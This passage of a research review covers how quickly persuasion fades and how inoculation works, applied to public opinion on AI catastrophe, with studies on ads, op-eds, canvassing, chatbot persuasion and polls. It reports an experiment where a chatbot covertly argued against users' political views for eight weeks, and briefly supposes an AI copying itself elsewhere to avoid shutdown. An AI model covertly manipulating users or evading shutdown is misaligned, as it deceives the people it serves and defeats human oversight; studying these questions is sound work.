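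Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone, while others first discussed the issue in small groups. When everyone in a group had read the same version of the article, it influenced opinion as much as it did without discussion. When a group included readers of both versions, the difference in opinion between the two sets of readers disappeared.

An article's effect therefore depended on whether members of the group disagreed. Even a brief conversation with people who had read something else was enough to cancel it, without a rebuttal from a politician or expert. The effect also faded within days among people who had no such conversation.

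Conversations about AI will often include some disagreement. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. At that rate, the chance that four randomly chosen Americans would all be concerned is about 28% (0.73⁴), so most such groups would include at least one person who wasn't. But friends tend to resemble each other, and one doubter among three worried people may have less effect than the even split in Druckman and Nelson's groups. A mixed conversation would also weaken the effect of a reassuring article, so it wouldn't necessarily make people less worried.

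### How far this applies to AI

Many people probably first met warnings about AI in films, and then in news coverage of statements by researchers and company heads. If they base their opinions on what they remember, a later rebuttal should have the advantage while it is fresh. But new incidents and reassurances keep arriving, so they could become more and less worried many times without settling on a view. If they instead formed an opinion as they heard the first warnings, a rebuttal would have to overcome it. The Harvard survey gives a slight hint of this second possibility, because newcomers to the subject became more confident as well as more worried.

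Familiarity could make warnings look weaker in experiments than they are. A person who has already heard many warnings may hardly respond to one more, while a good counterargument may be new to them. The climate experiment had the same imbalance. A researcher who finds that a rebuttal moves people further than a warning therefore needs to know what participants had heard before the study.

The evidence on climate applies less well to AI where party loyalty is involved. By the time McCright and colleagues ran their experiment, American conservatives had heard climate science disputed for two decades. Opinion on AI is newer and less divided by party, and Republicans are nearly as likely as voters overall to put safety ahead of innovation. Fewer people have a partisan reason to reject either the warning or the rebuttal, so both might move opinion more than similar messages do on climate. That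 could change if party leaders take opposite sides.

The strength of the counterargument also matters, but researchers have not yet rated objections to warnings of AI catastrophe for strength, as Chong and Druckman did with the arguments they tested. Participants in the Engagious focus groups did not believe many of the promised benefits of AI, which suggests that optimism alone may be a weak frame. An argument that a safety law would destroy local jobs might be much stronger, even though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

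Schmid and Betsch's results are the hardest to apply to AI, because the advocates in their experiments were defending well-established science. AI experts openly disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and some of the best-known sceptics of that risk are leading AI researchers. Exposing the tricks of science denial would be a poor answer to someone like LeCun, who may be wrong about AI but is not denying an established result.

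Open disagreement may also weaken the warning before any sceptic speaks. McCright and colleagues describe an experiment by Morton and others in which a message about possible losses from climate change made people more willing to act when it presented the effects as fairly certain rather than uncertain. Researchers who warn about AI catastrophe usually say they don't know how likely it is. Sceptics who are equally candid have the same difficulty, because few people will be fully reassured to hear that extinction is improbable.

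## How fast changed opinions fade

A message can lose its effect even if nobody argues against it. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, the first message had mostly worn off by the time people saw the opposing one. Some effects fade much faster than others. Televised campaign ads can lose all their effect within a week, while a ten-minute doorstep conversation can still affect opinions three months later.

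Most survey experiments end within minutes, so they can't detect whether changed opinions fade. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Alexander Coppock quotes other political scientists who think the relevant periods are "measured in weeks, or months, not minutes". He writes that an effect might fade because people forget what they read, or because the original result was a demand effect and they never changed their minds.

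### Campaign ads

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) tested about $2 million of television and radio advertising from Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. In January 2006, the campaign let researchers randomly choose when its television ads would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. The researchers tracked opinion with a daily telephone poll.

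Washington Monthly (2012) quotes the main result, which is that Perry's vote share rose by 4.73 percentage points for every 1,000 gross rating points in the week the ads ran. That is enough advertising for the average household to see an ad about ten times. One week later, the effect was −0.17 points, essentially zero. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the main ad showed Texan landscapes and ended with the words "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?" It gave viewers a pleasant feeling about Perry but few facts to remember.

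Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured day by day how the effect of campaign ads faded. They compared the number of ads in each media market with about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign. The effect fell by half in about four days, and roughly 5–10% of it remained after six weeks.

In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the effect of ads was larger at first, but its half-life was only one to two days. Hill and colleagues found no sign of it after about five days, though few candidates advertised early enough for them to detect a small lasting effect.

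The paper suggests that the effect faded quickly because most viewers judged the candidates from memory, and that the small part that lasted came from the few who updated their opinions as they watched.

Even a brief effect can matter if people vote before it fades. Hill and colleagues also examined county election results, and found that ads from the last day of the 2000 campaign had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as ads from the previous six weeks. They concluded that ads in lower-level races can win votes only temporarily. A last-minute burst of ads against an AI law could therefore defeat it in a public vote even if most voters returned to their earlier opinions a week later.

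News of real events can affect opinion for longer than ads do. Hill and colleagues describe two studies of American support for the Iraq War, which fell after reports of casualties and then recovered. In one study the effect lasted about 30 days, and in the other it took about 30 days to fall by half. An alarming AI incident might similarly raise concern for weeks without changing it permanently.

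### Articles and doorstep conversations

Newspaper opinion pieces, or op-eds, give readers more information than campaign ads do. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk to read one of five published op-eds or nothing. All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions, on subjects such as a flat tax and the benefits of Wall Street. The researchers asked participants for their opinions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days.

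The op-eds initially moved opinion by 0.4 to 0.9 points on seven-point scales. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it hardly shrank further by day 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that part of the effect fades quickly because an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind only briefly, while part lasts because readers also gain new information.

One of the five op-eds argued against alarm about climate change, saying that natural causes contribute to it and that politicians were bullying scientists who questioned "alarmist claims". Readers moved 0.43 points away from calling climate change a crisis and towards calling it "not a problem at all". This was the smallest of the five effects, but it shows that one sceptical article can change opinions on a familiar danger. The researchers report that the effects persisted to a similar degree across the topics.

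Other climate messages have faded faster. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks after they saw persuasive messages about climate change. A single message kept only 32% of its effect after one week.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) found the longest-lasting effects of human persuasion when they tested a door-to-door campaign in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes, either about this prejudice or, for comparison, about recycling. The researchers then sent 501 of these voters online surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, without revealing any connection to the visit.

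People who had discussed prejudice were more accepting of transgender people in every survey. They rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer than the comparison group did. But in the first two surveys, the two groups did not differ in their support for a local law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know the word "transgender", and defined it in later surveys.

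During the six-week survey, the researchers also showed everyone an ad opposing such laws and asked about the law again. They measured support on a scale from −3 to 3.

| When people answered | Extra support among those who had the conversation |
|---|---|
| Six weeks, before the opposing ad | 0.36 points |
| Six weeks, just after the opposing ad | 0.40 points |
| Three months | 0.30 points |

The ad reduced support in both groups, but the gap between them stayed about the same. By three months, the ad's effect had worn off and support in both groups had returned to roughly its earlier level. The conversation's effect was still present then, despite the opposing ad.

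The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Broockman and Kalla used one-sided tests for the last two figures, and neither would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. Participants also saw the ad only once, online, whereas an opposition campaign would repeat it for weeks.

### Conversations with chatbots

Research on conspiracy theories found the most durable effect of a chatbot conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model answered their particular claims with evidence, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. Nieman Lab quotes the researchers as saying that this effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

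These figures come from the original publication. The study's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has included correction files since September 2026, and its summary now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

On ordinary political questions, chatbots' effects have faded much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. In the first of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

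A newer experiment has a much longer follow-up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text with an AI or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

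In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The median gap was ten months.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its initial size but was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect. Both figures in each row come from the same conversations, so the fall isn't due to people dropping out.

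About 14% of the AI's effect remained at follow-up, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but that doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer. The interval for the human persuaders includes anything from none of their effect remaining to about a quarter of it. The AI may have been ahead at follow-up mainly because it moved people further to begin with.

There was less evidence of lasting changes in behaviour. In a separate part of the study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI initially raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group. When the same people received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

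### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Outside a study, few people sit down for a long persuasive conversation, and they are more likely to come across an argument briefly while doing something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared these two kinds of exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

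The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In support for a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, although the 1-point change was not statistically significant.

This is partly because people rarely encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never to 40% of the group. But people who were likely to see more of these arguments, judging by their earlier conversations, were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

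Fading may explain some of the rest. The covert effect was 0.034 overall, 0.059 among people who had a suitable conversation within a week of the final survey, and 0.099 among those who had one within a day. Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because people who talk about the economy just before a survey may differ from those who don't, and Velez and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance.

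The open conversation's effect of 0.36 was measured right after the conversation, when it was at its largest. If it faded as quickly as the chatbot effects in the two British studies, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after ten months. The effect of the covert arguments would presumably shrink too once the arguments stopped, so the two effects would not necessarily end up equal. Still, comparing an effect measured after a few minutes with one measured after weeks of ordinary use can be misleading.

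In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive or balanced about it. The positive version initially moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101, so about 60% remained. That estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be as low as 13% or as high as 100%.

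### Working out a half-life

If an effect faded at a constant rate, it would lose the same fraction of whatever remained each day. One follow-up would then be enough to calculate its half-life:

half-life = time to follow-up × ln 2 / ln(1 / retained share)

For the one-month chatbot study, the midpoint of 39% gives a half-life of 30 × 0.693 / 0.942, or about 22 days. The same calculation gives very different half-lives for other studies.

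| Message | Study | Time to follow-up | Retained share | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message about climate | *Repeated Messaging* | 1 week | 32% | 4 days |
| Op-ed | Coppock and colleagues | 10 days | about 50% | 10 days |
| Conversation about social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% | 4 weeks |
| Op-ed | Coppock and colleagues | 30 days | about 50% | 30 days |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | about 39% | 3 weeks |
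| Conversation with AI | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 10 months | about 15% | 3.6 months |

The implied half-life tends to be longer when researchers wait longer to follow up. This would happen if effects faded quickly at first and then slowly, because a later follow-up includes more of the slow period.

The op-ed study gives the clearest evidence because it followed the same people throughout. About half of the effect remained after 30 days, whereas a constant half-life of 10 days would have left only an eighth.

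No constant rate of fading fits the results of both British chatbot studies. The earlier study found 39% of the effect remaining after one month, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. At that rate, the 12.9-point effect in the later study would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but it was still 1.9 points. That slower decline implies a half-life of about 3.6 months, which would have left 83% of the earlier study's effect after one month.

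Alternatively, part of the effect may fade while the rest is permanent. If 15% is permanent and the rest has a half-life of about 17 days, 39% of the effect would remain after one month and 15% after ten. But this formula has two adjustable numbers and only two measurements to fit, so the good fit doesn't show that it is right. The remaining 15% might also be fading, very slowly. A curve that keeps falling at an ever slower rate could pass through the same two points and would leave about 24% after three months, compared with 17% under the first formula. A follow-up at three months could help distinguish the two.

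Estimates of how fast an effect fades depend on which curve is fitted, even when the data are the same. Hill and colleagues found that one standard curve gave the effect of presidential ads a half-life of 11 days, while another gave 2 days. The curves that fitted best dropped steeply and then flattened out.

The British studies also used different AI models and issues, and the later study had longer conversations, all of which could affect how long persuasion lasted. The ten-month estimate is uncertain too. Its confidence interval corresponds to a retained share of 3% to 26%, and some participants were followed up after only five months. The researchers did not register their plan for the follow-up in advance.

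### What slows the fading

Psychologists have tried many ways of making persuasion last. Hill and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote out their reactions to a message, heard it several times or listened to it in a "gruff and stern" voice. These methods often worked, but the effort involved shows how hard it is to change opinions durably under ordinary conditions.

One common explanation is that opinions last longer when people have thought hard about them. To encourage hard thinking, the canvassers in Miami told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked them to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides and finally asked whether the conversation had changed their minds. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that they can't be sure this was why the effect lasted, because they did not test the conversation without these steps.

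The later British study gives some reason to doubt this theory. The AI models sent long messages almost instantly, so people had less opportunity to question each claim than they did with a human. Under this theory, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect, but at least as large a share of it remained.

Effortful thinking is also less common outside the laboratory. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mitchell repeated Lodge's test of running judgements but spread the information about candidates over several weeks. Participants' opinions then depended mostly on what they had learned that week.

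Personal relevance can make people think harder. The Miami canvassers asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to use that experience to imagine being transgender. Hill and colleagues suggest that the effects of ads for lower-level races fade faster partly because voters care less about those races. If the same is true of AI, fear of losing a job might last longer than fear of extinction, which is further from most people's experience. The messages about jobs and children that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' study might therefore also have longer-lasting effects, but the study did not test this.

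Repetition also helps changed opinions last, at least while it continues. In the climate study, people who saw three messages kept 83% of the effect a week later, compared with 32% for people who saw one. But the extra messages did not make the effect larger, and their advantage had disappeared after eight weeks, when only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. The effect of the repeated remarks in the experiment by Velez and colleagues didn't grow over time either, perhaps because each remark was too brief.

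These results fit Hill and colleagues' conclusion about mass communication in general, that a steady flow of messages can sustain an opinion even if each message has only a short-lived effect. Public concern about AI could thus stay high for years because new warnings and incidents keep arriving, without anyone forming a lasting opinion. If news coverage shifted to other topics, that concern might fall quickly.

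### What might remain of a warning about AI

Neither Georgiadis nor Kestin and Soares contacted their participants again, so neither study shows how long the changes it measured lasted. Georgiadis found that the mean stated probability rose 6.8 points, from 13.5%, and the chatbot studies allow a rough guess at how long that rise lasted.

| Time after the warning | Assumed retained share | Remaining rise | Mean stated probability |
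|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 6.8 points | 20.3% |
| One month | 39% | about 2.7 points | about 16.2% |
| Ten months | 15% | about 1 point | about 14.5% |

This is an extrapolation from British policy debates, not a measurement of opinion about AI. It assumes that the warning caused the whole rise and that nothing else changes people's views in the meantime.

The format of the warning could raise or lower the answer. If its effect faded as the op-eds' did, about 3.4 points would remain after a month, but if it faded as the single climate message's did, only about 2.2 points would remain after a week. An article or short video may also have a smaller lasting effect than a conversation that responds to a person's own doubts. But a warning about AI may give people facts they haven't heard, and new information seems to be the part of a message that lasts.

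Reassurance would probably fade too. Suppose a rebuttal lowered a worried person's stated probability from 20% to 13%. If 39% of that change remained after a month and 15% after ten months, their estimate would rise back to about 17% and then 19%. A single counterargument could therefore appear to have a large effect in a survey taken the same day but have little effect on that person's alarm by the following year.

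## Inoculation: warning people about a counterargument before they hear it

Schmid and Betsch found that replying to someone who denies scientific evidence limits the damage they do. Inoculation gives people the reply in advance, along with a weakened version of the counterargument, so that they resist the full version when they meet it later. People who warn about AI catastrophe could use it, and so could people who think the danger is exaggerated. But most of the evidence comes from issues on which one side was factually wrong, which is often not the case with AI.

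### Toothbrushing and other undefended beliefs

The term "inoculation" comes from an analogy with vaccines. The psychologist William McGuire (1961) argued in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. Someone who has never heard an objection can be very confident and still have no answer to the first good one, much as a person raised in a germ-free room has little resistance to disease.

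In inoculation theory, a mild attack on a belief makes people realise that it is vulnerable, which motivates them to defend it. Later researchers call this part "threat". The refutation then gives people a way to defend the belief.

McGuire tested the theory on 168 psychology students, using health beliefs that nearly everyone accepted, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read a supportive message, which gave reasons for the belief. Others read a refutation, which mentioned two objections and answered them. The students then read a message attacking the belief and rated how much they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

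| What students read | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the belief | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive message, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supportive message, then attack using new objections | 11.25 |

The refutation prevented nearly all the damage from objections it had answered, but none from new ones. Adding supportive reasons to the refutation prevented about half of the damage from new objections.

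Before any attack, the supportive message alone had looked best, with an average of 13.48. A researcher who stopped measuring there would have recommended a message that gave little protection. The AI experiments in which people read only a warning and answered questions minutes later could lead to the same mistake.

Within a single session, the refutation worked equally well whether students read it before or after the attack. But a delay seemed to matter in two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week after the refutation and refuting some objections also protected people against others. McGuire suspected that people needed time to think of reasons of their own.

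He also doubted that all these results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a motive to defend it, so supportive reasons alone might help them more. AI catastrophe is controversial, but many people have thought about it so little that their opinion may be as undefended as the students' views on toothbrushing.

Researchers have since tested inoculation on many disputed subjects. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who had read nothing, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Inoculation also worked better than supportive messages.

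O'Keefe's review showed that mentioning the other side is not enough. The Harvard event was closer to an inoculation because Soares answered the objections, but nobody tested whether it helped the audience resist a later rebuttal.

### Refuting a claim or exposing a technique

An inoculation can refute a specific claim, as the toothbrushing messages did, or teach people to recognise a misleading technique on any subject. In passive inoculation, people read a refutation or watch a video, while in active inoculation they produce arguments or misleading content themselves. In the online game Bad News, for example, players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques, including trolling and impersonation.

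Refuting specific claims tends to give stronger protection than teaching a technique, according to research that Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) cite in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Teaching a technique protects against a wider range of claims, including ones nobody has made yet.

An inoculation about AI might address a specific claim, such as that a computer can do only what someone has programmed it to do. It might instead teach people to recognise techniques of argument, such as when a sceptic demands certainty before taking any precaution, or when someone warning of catastrophe extends a graph far beyond its data.

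### A petition against the scientific consensus

The best-known test on a politically divisive subject is *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017). To find the strongest opposing message, the researchers first showed 1,000 Americans six common claims by opponents of climate action. People found the claim that scientists disagree about human-caused climate change both the most familiar and the most convincing. That claim came from a real petition, which says that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed it.

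In the main experiment, 2,167 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after seeing different material. The consensus message was a pie chart giving the figure as 97%. A general inoculation warned that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to make scientists seem divided, and repeated that climate scientists hardly disagree. A detailed inoculation also pointed out that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of them had a background in climate science.

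| What people saw | Change in estimated agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | +0.4 |
| Consensus message | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, then petition | −0.5 |
| Consensus message, general inoculation, then petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, both inoculations, then petition | +12.7 |

Without an inoculation, the petition cancelled the whole effect of the consensus message. The general inoculation preserved about a third of the effect, and the detailed one preserved about two-thirds. The inoculations helped Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

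The petition lowered estimates by 9 points among people who saw nothing else, but by about 20 points among people who had just seen the pie chart (from +19.7 to −0.5). The second group may have found it easy to go back to an answer they had given a few minutes earlier. If AI is similar, a rebuttal would undo alarm from a recent warning much more easily than alarm people had felt for years. Experiments that begin with a warning would then make public concern look more fragile than it is.

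Repetition may explain some of the apparent protection, because both inoculated groups read about the consensus twice and no other group did. The experiment mainly changed what people thought scientists believed. The messages had no notable effect on worry about climate change, and the consensus message increased support for public action only slightly. An inoculation about expert opinion on AI could likewise protect people's knowledge of what experts think while doing little to protect their alarm or their support for a law.

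In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found that explaining a misleading technique in advance reduced the influence of climate misinformation. They also found that people underestimated scientific agreement more after news coverage that gave contrarians as much space as climate scientists.

Giving both sides equal space is misleading when nearly all scientists agree, but it may be fair on AI, because experts are so divided that an accurate pie chart could not show 97% of them on either side.

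### How long protection lasts

Maertens and colleagues tested a text inoculation against the same petition, but varied the delay before people saw it. Some of the 1,825 participants saw the petition immediately, and others after about 8 or 29 days. Another group reread the inoculation after about 8 days as a booster, then saw the petition on about day 29.

| When people saw the petition | Advantage over people without an inoculation, in standard deviations |
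|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 |
| After 8 days | 0.38 |
| After 29 days | 0.28 |
| After 29 days, with a booster | 0.48 |

About half of the advantage remained after 8 days and 38% after 29 days. The effects of op-eds and chatbot conversations fade at a similar rate. The booster appeared to help, but the difference between one dose and two was not statistically significant.

Part of the inoculation's advantage seems to have come from ordinary persuasion rather than resistance to the petition. When the petition came immediately, inoculated people raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 7.3 points, while people without an inoculation lowered theirs by 4.8. More than half of the 12-point gap therefore came from inoculated people rising above their starting point.

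The researchers also tested inoculations that teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. Right after playing the game Bad News, people rated misleading posts as less reliable than a control group did, by 0.78 standard deviations. Nine days later, the difference was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. A short video about manipulative emotional language had a smaller initial effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but the effect was still 0.23 after 29 days.

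What people remembered mattered more than how motivated they felt. A booster video that reviewed how to spot emotional language left an advantage of 0.44 after 29 days, while one that only reminded people of the threat from misinformation left 0.26, hardly more than no booster. Banas and Rains also found no significant link between feeling threatened and resisting an attack. The refutation seems to produce most of the resistance, and the sense of threat may matter less than it does in the original theory.

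Researchers can also unintentionally strengthen an inoculation, because answering questions about misleading posts gives people practice. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that Bad News can have detectable effects for up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) summarises a 2021 study in which the effect was negligible after nine weeks without repeated testing. Someone who plays once and never answers another survey may lose the protection sooner than studies with frequent tests suggest.

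### Whether people start to doubt everything

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham make a more basic criticism of most research on Bad News, which asked whether players rated false news as less reliable after the game. Lower ratings could mean that players had become better at spotting falsehoods, or that they had begun to distrust all news.

In an invented example, a reader sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true and four of the false. After playing the game, the reader believes only two of the false ones, which looks like success. But the reader now also believes only six of the true ones. Signal detection theory, a method for separating these two kinds of change, measures the ability to tell true from false as

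d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Before the game, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. Afterwards it is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is also 1.09. The reader has become more suspicious but no more discerning. If the reader had still believed eight true headlines, d′ would have risen to 1.68.

Using a more flexible version of this method, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. Compared with control groups, players did not become significantly better at telling true news from false (an effect of 0.08 standard deviations), but they became more inclined to call any news false (0.41). Similarly, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by four teams of psychology students in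 which Bad News reduced belief in true tweets as much as in false ones, or nearly as much.

Some inoculation researchers acknowledged the problem and tried to fix it. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added exercises to an inoculation game that told players whether their judgements were right. In one experiment with 2,558 people, the game with exercises improved discernment slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, while the game alone did not improve it.

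Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) disputed the criticism in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

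It did not end the dispute. In December 2025 the critics published a new test, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), in which 150 Indian adults rated headlines before and after playing. Neither their discernment nor their general scepticism changed. However, Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A much smaller improvement could easily be missed among 150 people and still be detected among 37,000. The two results are therefore compatible if the games help a little, though a small benefit that fades within weeks may not be very useful.

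Text inoculations may be less likely to make people distrustful in general, though the evidence is thin. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that would delay climate action. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements.

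General distrust could both sustain and weaken public alarm about AI, because the heads of AI companies both raise alarm and offer reassurance. People who learned to discount whatever those companies say might resist the claim that safety rules would ruin the industry, but they might also dismiss the companies' warnings about extinction.

### When the counterargument might be right

Anyone can check that Charles Darwin did not sign a petition about global warming, but nobody can yet check whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Much of both the sceptical case and the case for alarm is reasoned disagreement from people who know the subject.

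Either side could still write an inoculation. Someone who fears catastrophe might warn an audience to expect the claim that people can always switch off a dangerous AI, then explain how a capable system might copy itself elsewhere first. A sceptic might warn them to expect a long chain of plausible steps ending in disaster, then point out that five steps with a 70% chance each have only a 17% chance of all happening (0.7⁵). Both replies make assumptions that the other side disputes. The first assumes that an AI would have some reason to avoid being switched off, and the second assumes that there is only one route to disaster.

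Inoculation is ethically difficult because it teaches people to reject an argument before they have heard its strongest version. Weakening a bogus petition wrongs nobody, but presenting a weakened version of a real argument, such as LeCun's, is a straw man. On the other hand, honest advocates also answer objections they can foresee, and an audience that hears the objections and the replies knows more than one that hears neither.

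The refutation is easier to defend than the warning that comes with it. A refutation gives people reasons they can weigh against what they hear later. Telling people that anyone who objects is out to mislead them encourages them to stop listening, and it is false about sincere opponents. Campaigners can fairly point out that a company would lose money under a proposed law, but this doesn't show the company's argument is wrong. If the sense of threat adds as little as the booster experiments suggest, campaigners on either side could leave out the accusation and lose little protection against counterarguments.

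Refuting a straw man may also fail in practice. The students in McGuire's experiment had no protection against objections they had not seen refuted, and people who have heard only a straw man may take the best version of the argument for a new one. A fair test of a summary is whether opponents would accept it. This is achievable, since the concerned experts and sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could summarise each other's arguments well.

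Another practical problem is that objections vary. The view that other problems matter more is a judgement about priorities, which no fact about AI can refute by itself. Supporters of a safety law would also need answers about cost, China and bureaucracy, and an answer to one might not address the others.

### A four-group experiment on AI

An experiment that gave people a warning about AI catastrophe, with or without a rebuttal, would need only one more group to test inoculation too. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, then ask them how probable they think such a catastrophe is. The results here are invented.

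| Group | What people read | Average stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated text | 20% |
| Warning | A warning | 27% |
| Rebuttal | A warning, then a rebuttal | 22% |
| Inoculation | A warning that answers objections, then the rebuttal | 25% |

In this example the warning adds 7 percentage points, the rebuttal removes 5 of them, and the inoculation saves 3 of those 5. If W, R and I are the averages in the warning, rebuttal and inoculation groups,

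protection = (I − R) / (W − R) = (25 − 22) / (27 − 22) = 60%

The same formula gives 35% for the general inoculation in the climate experiment and 65% for the detailed one.

An experiment on AI would need more people than the climate experiment did, because warnings about AI have had smaller effects than the pie chart. If the standard deviation of people's answers were 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would require

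2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090 people per group

compared with about 360 in the climate experiment. Asking people for their estimate beforehand as well would bring the number down.

The plain warning should be as long as the inoculated one, with extra supporting arguments in place of the refutations. Otherwise the inoculated group might do better because it had read more. A committed sceptic should write the rebuttal, so that it is as strong as the ones people meet outside a survey. Some people should see a rebuttal with the objections the inoculation answered, and others should see one with different objections.

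Researchers could also delay the rebuttal by a month for half of the participants, to test whether protection lasts long enough for a real campaign. They should measure support for a specific policy as well as stated probability. They should also include some accurate but reassuring facts about AI, to see whether inoculated people reject them, which would mean they had become more stubborn without becoming better informed.

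A reversed version would reassure people about AI first and then warn them about it. If inoculation protected reassurance as well as it protected alarm, whichever side reached people first would have the advantage, at least until the protection wore off.

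## What polls from 2022 to 2026 show about lasting concern and party division

Nearly all the experiments on AI warnings ended within an hour or so, but the public has been hearing both the warnings and the objections since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Repeated polls show that Americans' overall concern has not faded since then, and on some measures it has risen a lot. Liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, but conservatives have not.

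Most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and long-run, comparable data are rare, according to Our World in Data. Several of the longer series also use online panels that anyone can join, which Roser warns can be badly misleading. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% in a randomly recruited panel. A panel that overstates alarm by the same amount every year would still show the trend correctly, so these series are better evidence of change than of how many people are worried.

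### Concern before September 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports results from a survey series on extinction that goes back to December 2022. The Observatory asks about 300 Americans on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures how many people think of AI without being prompted.

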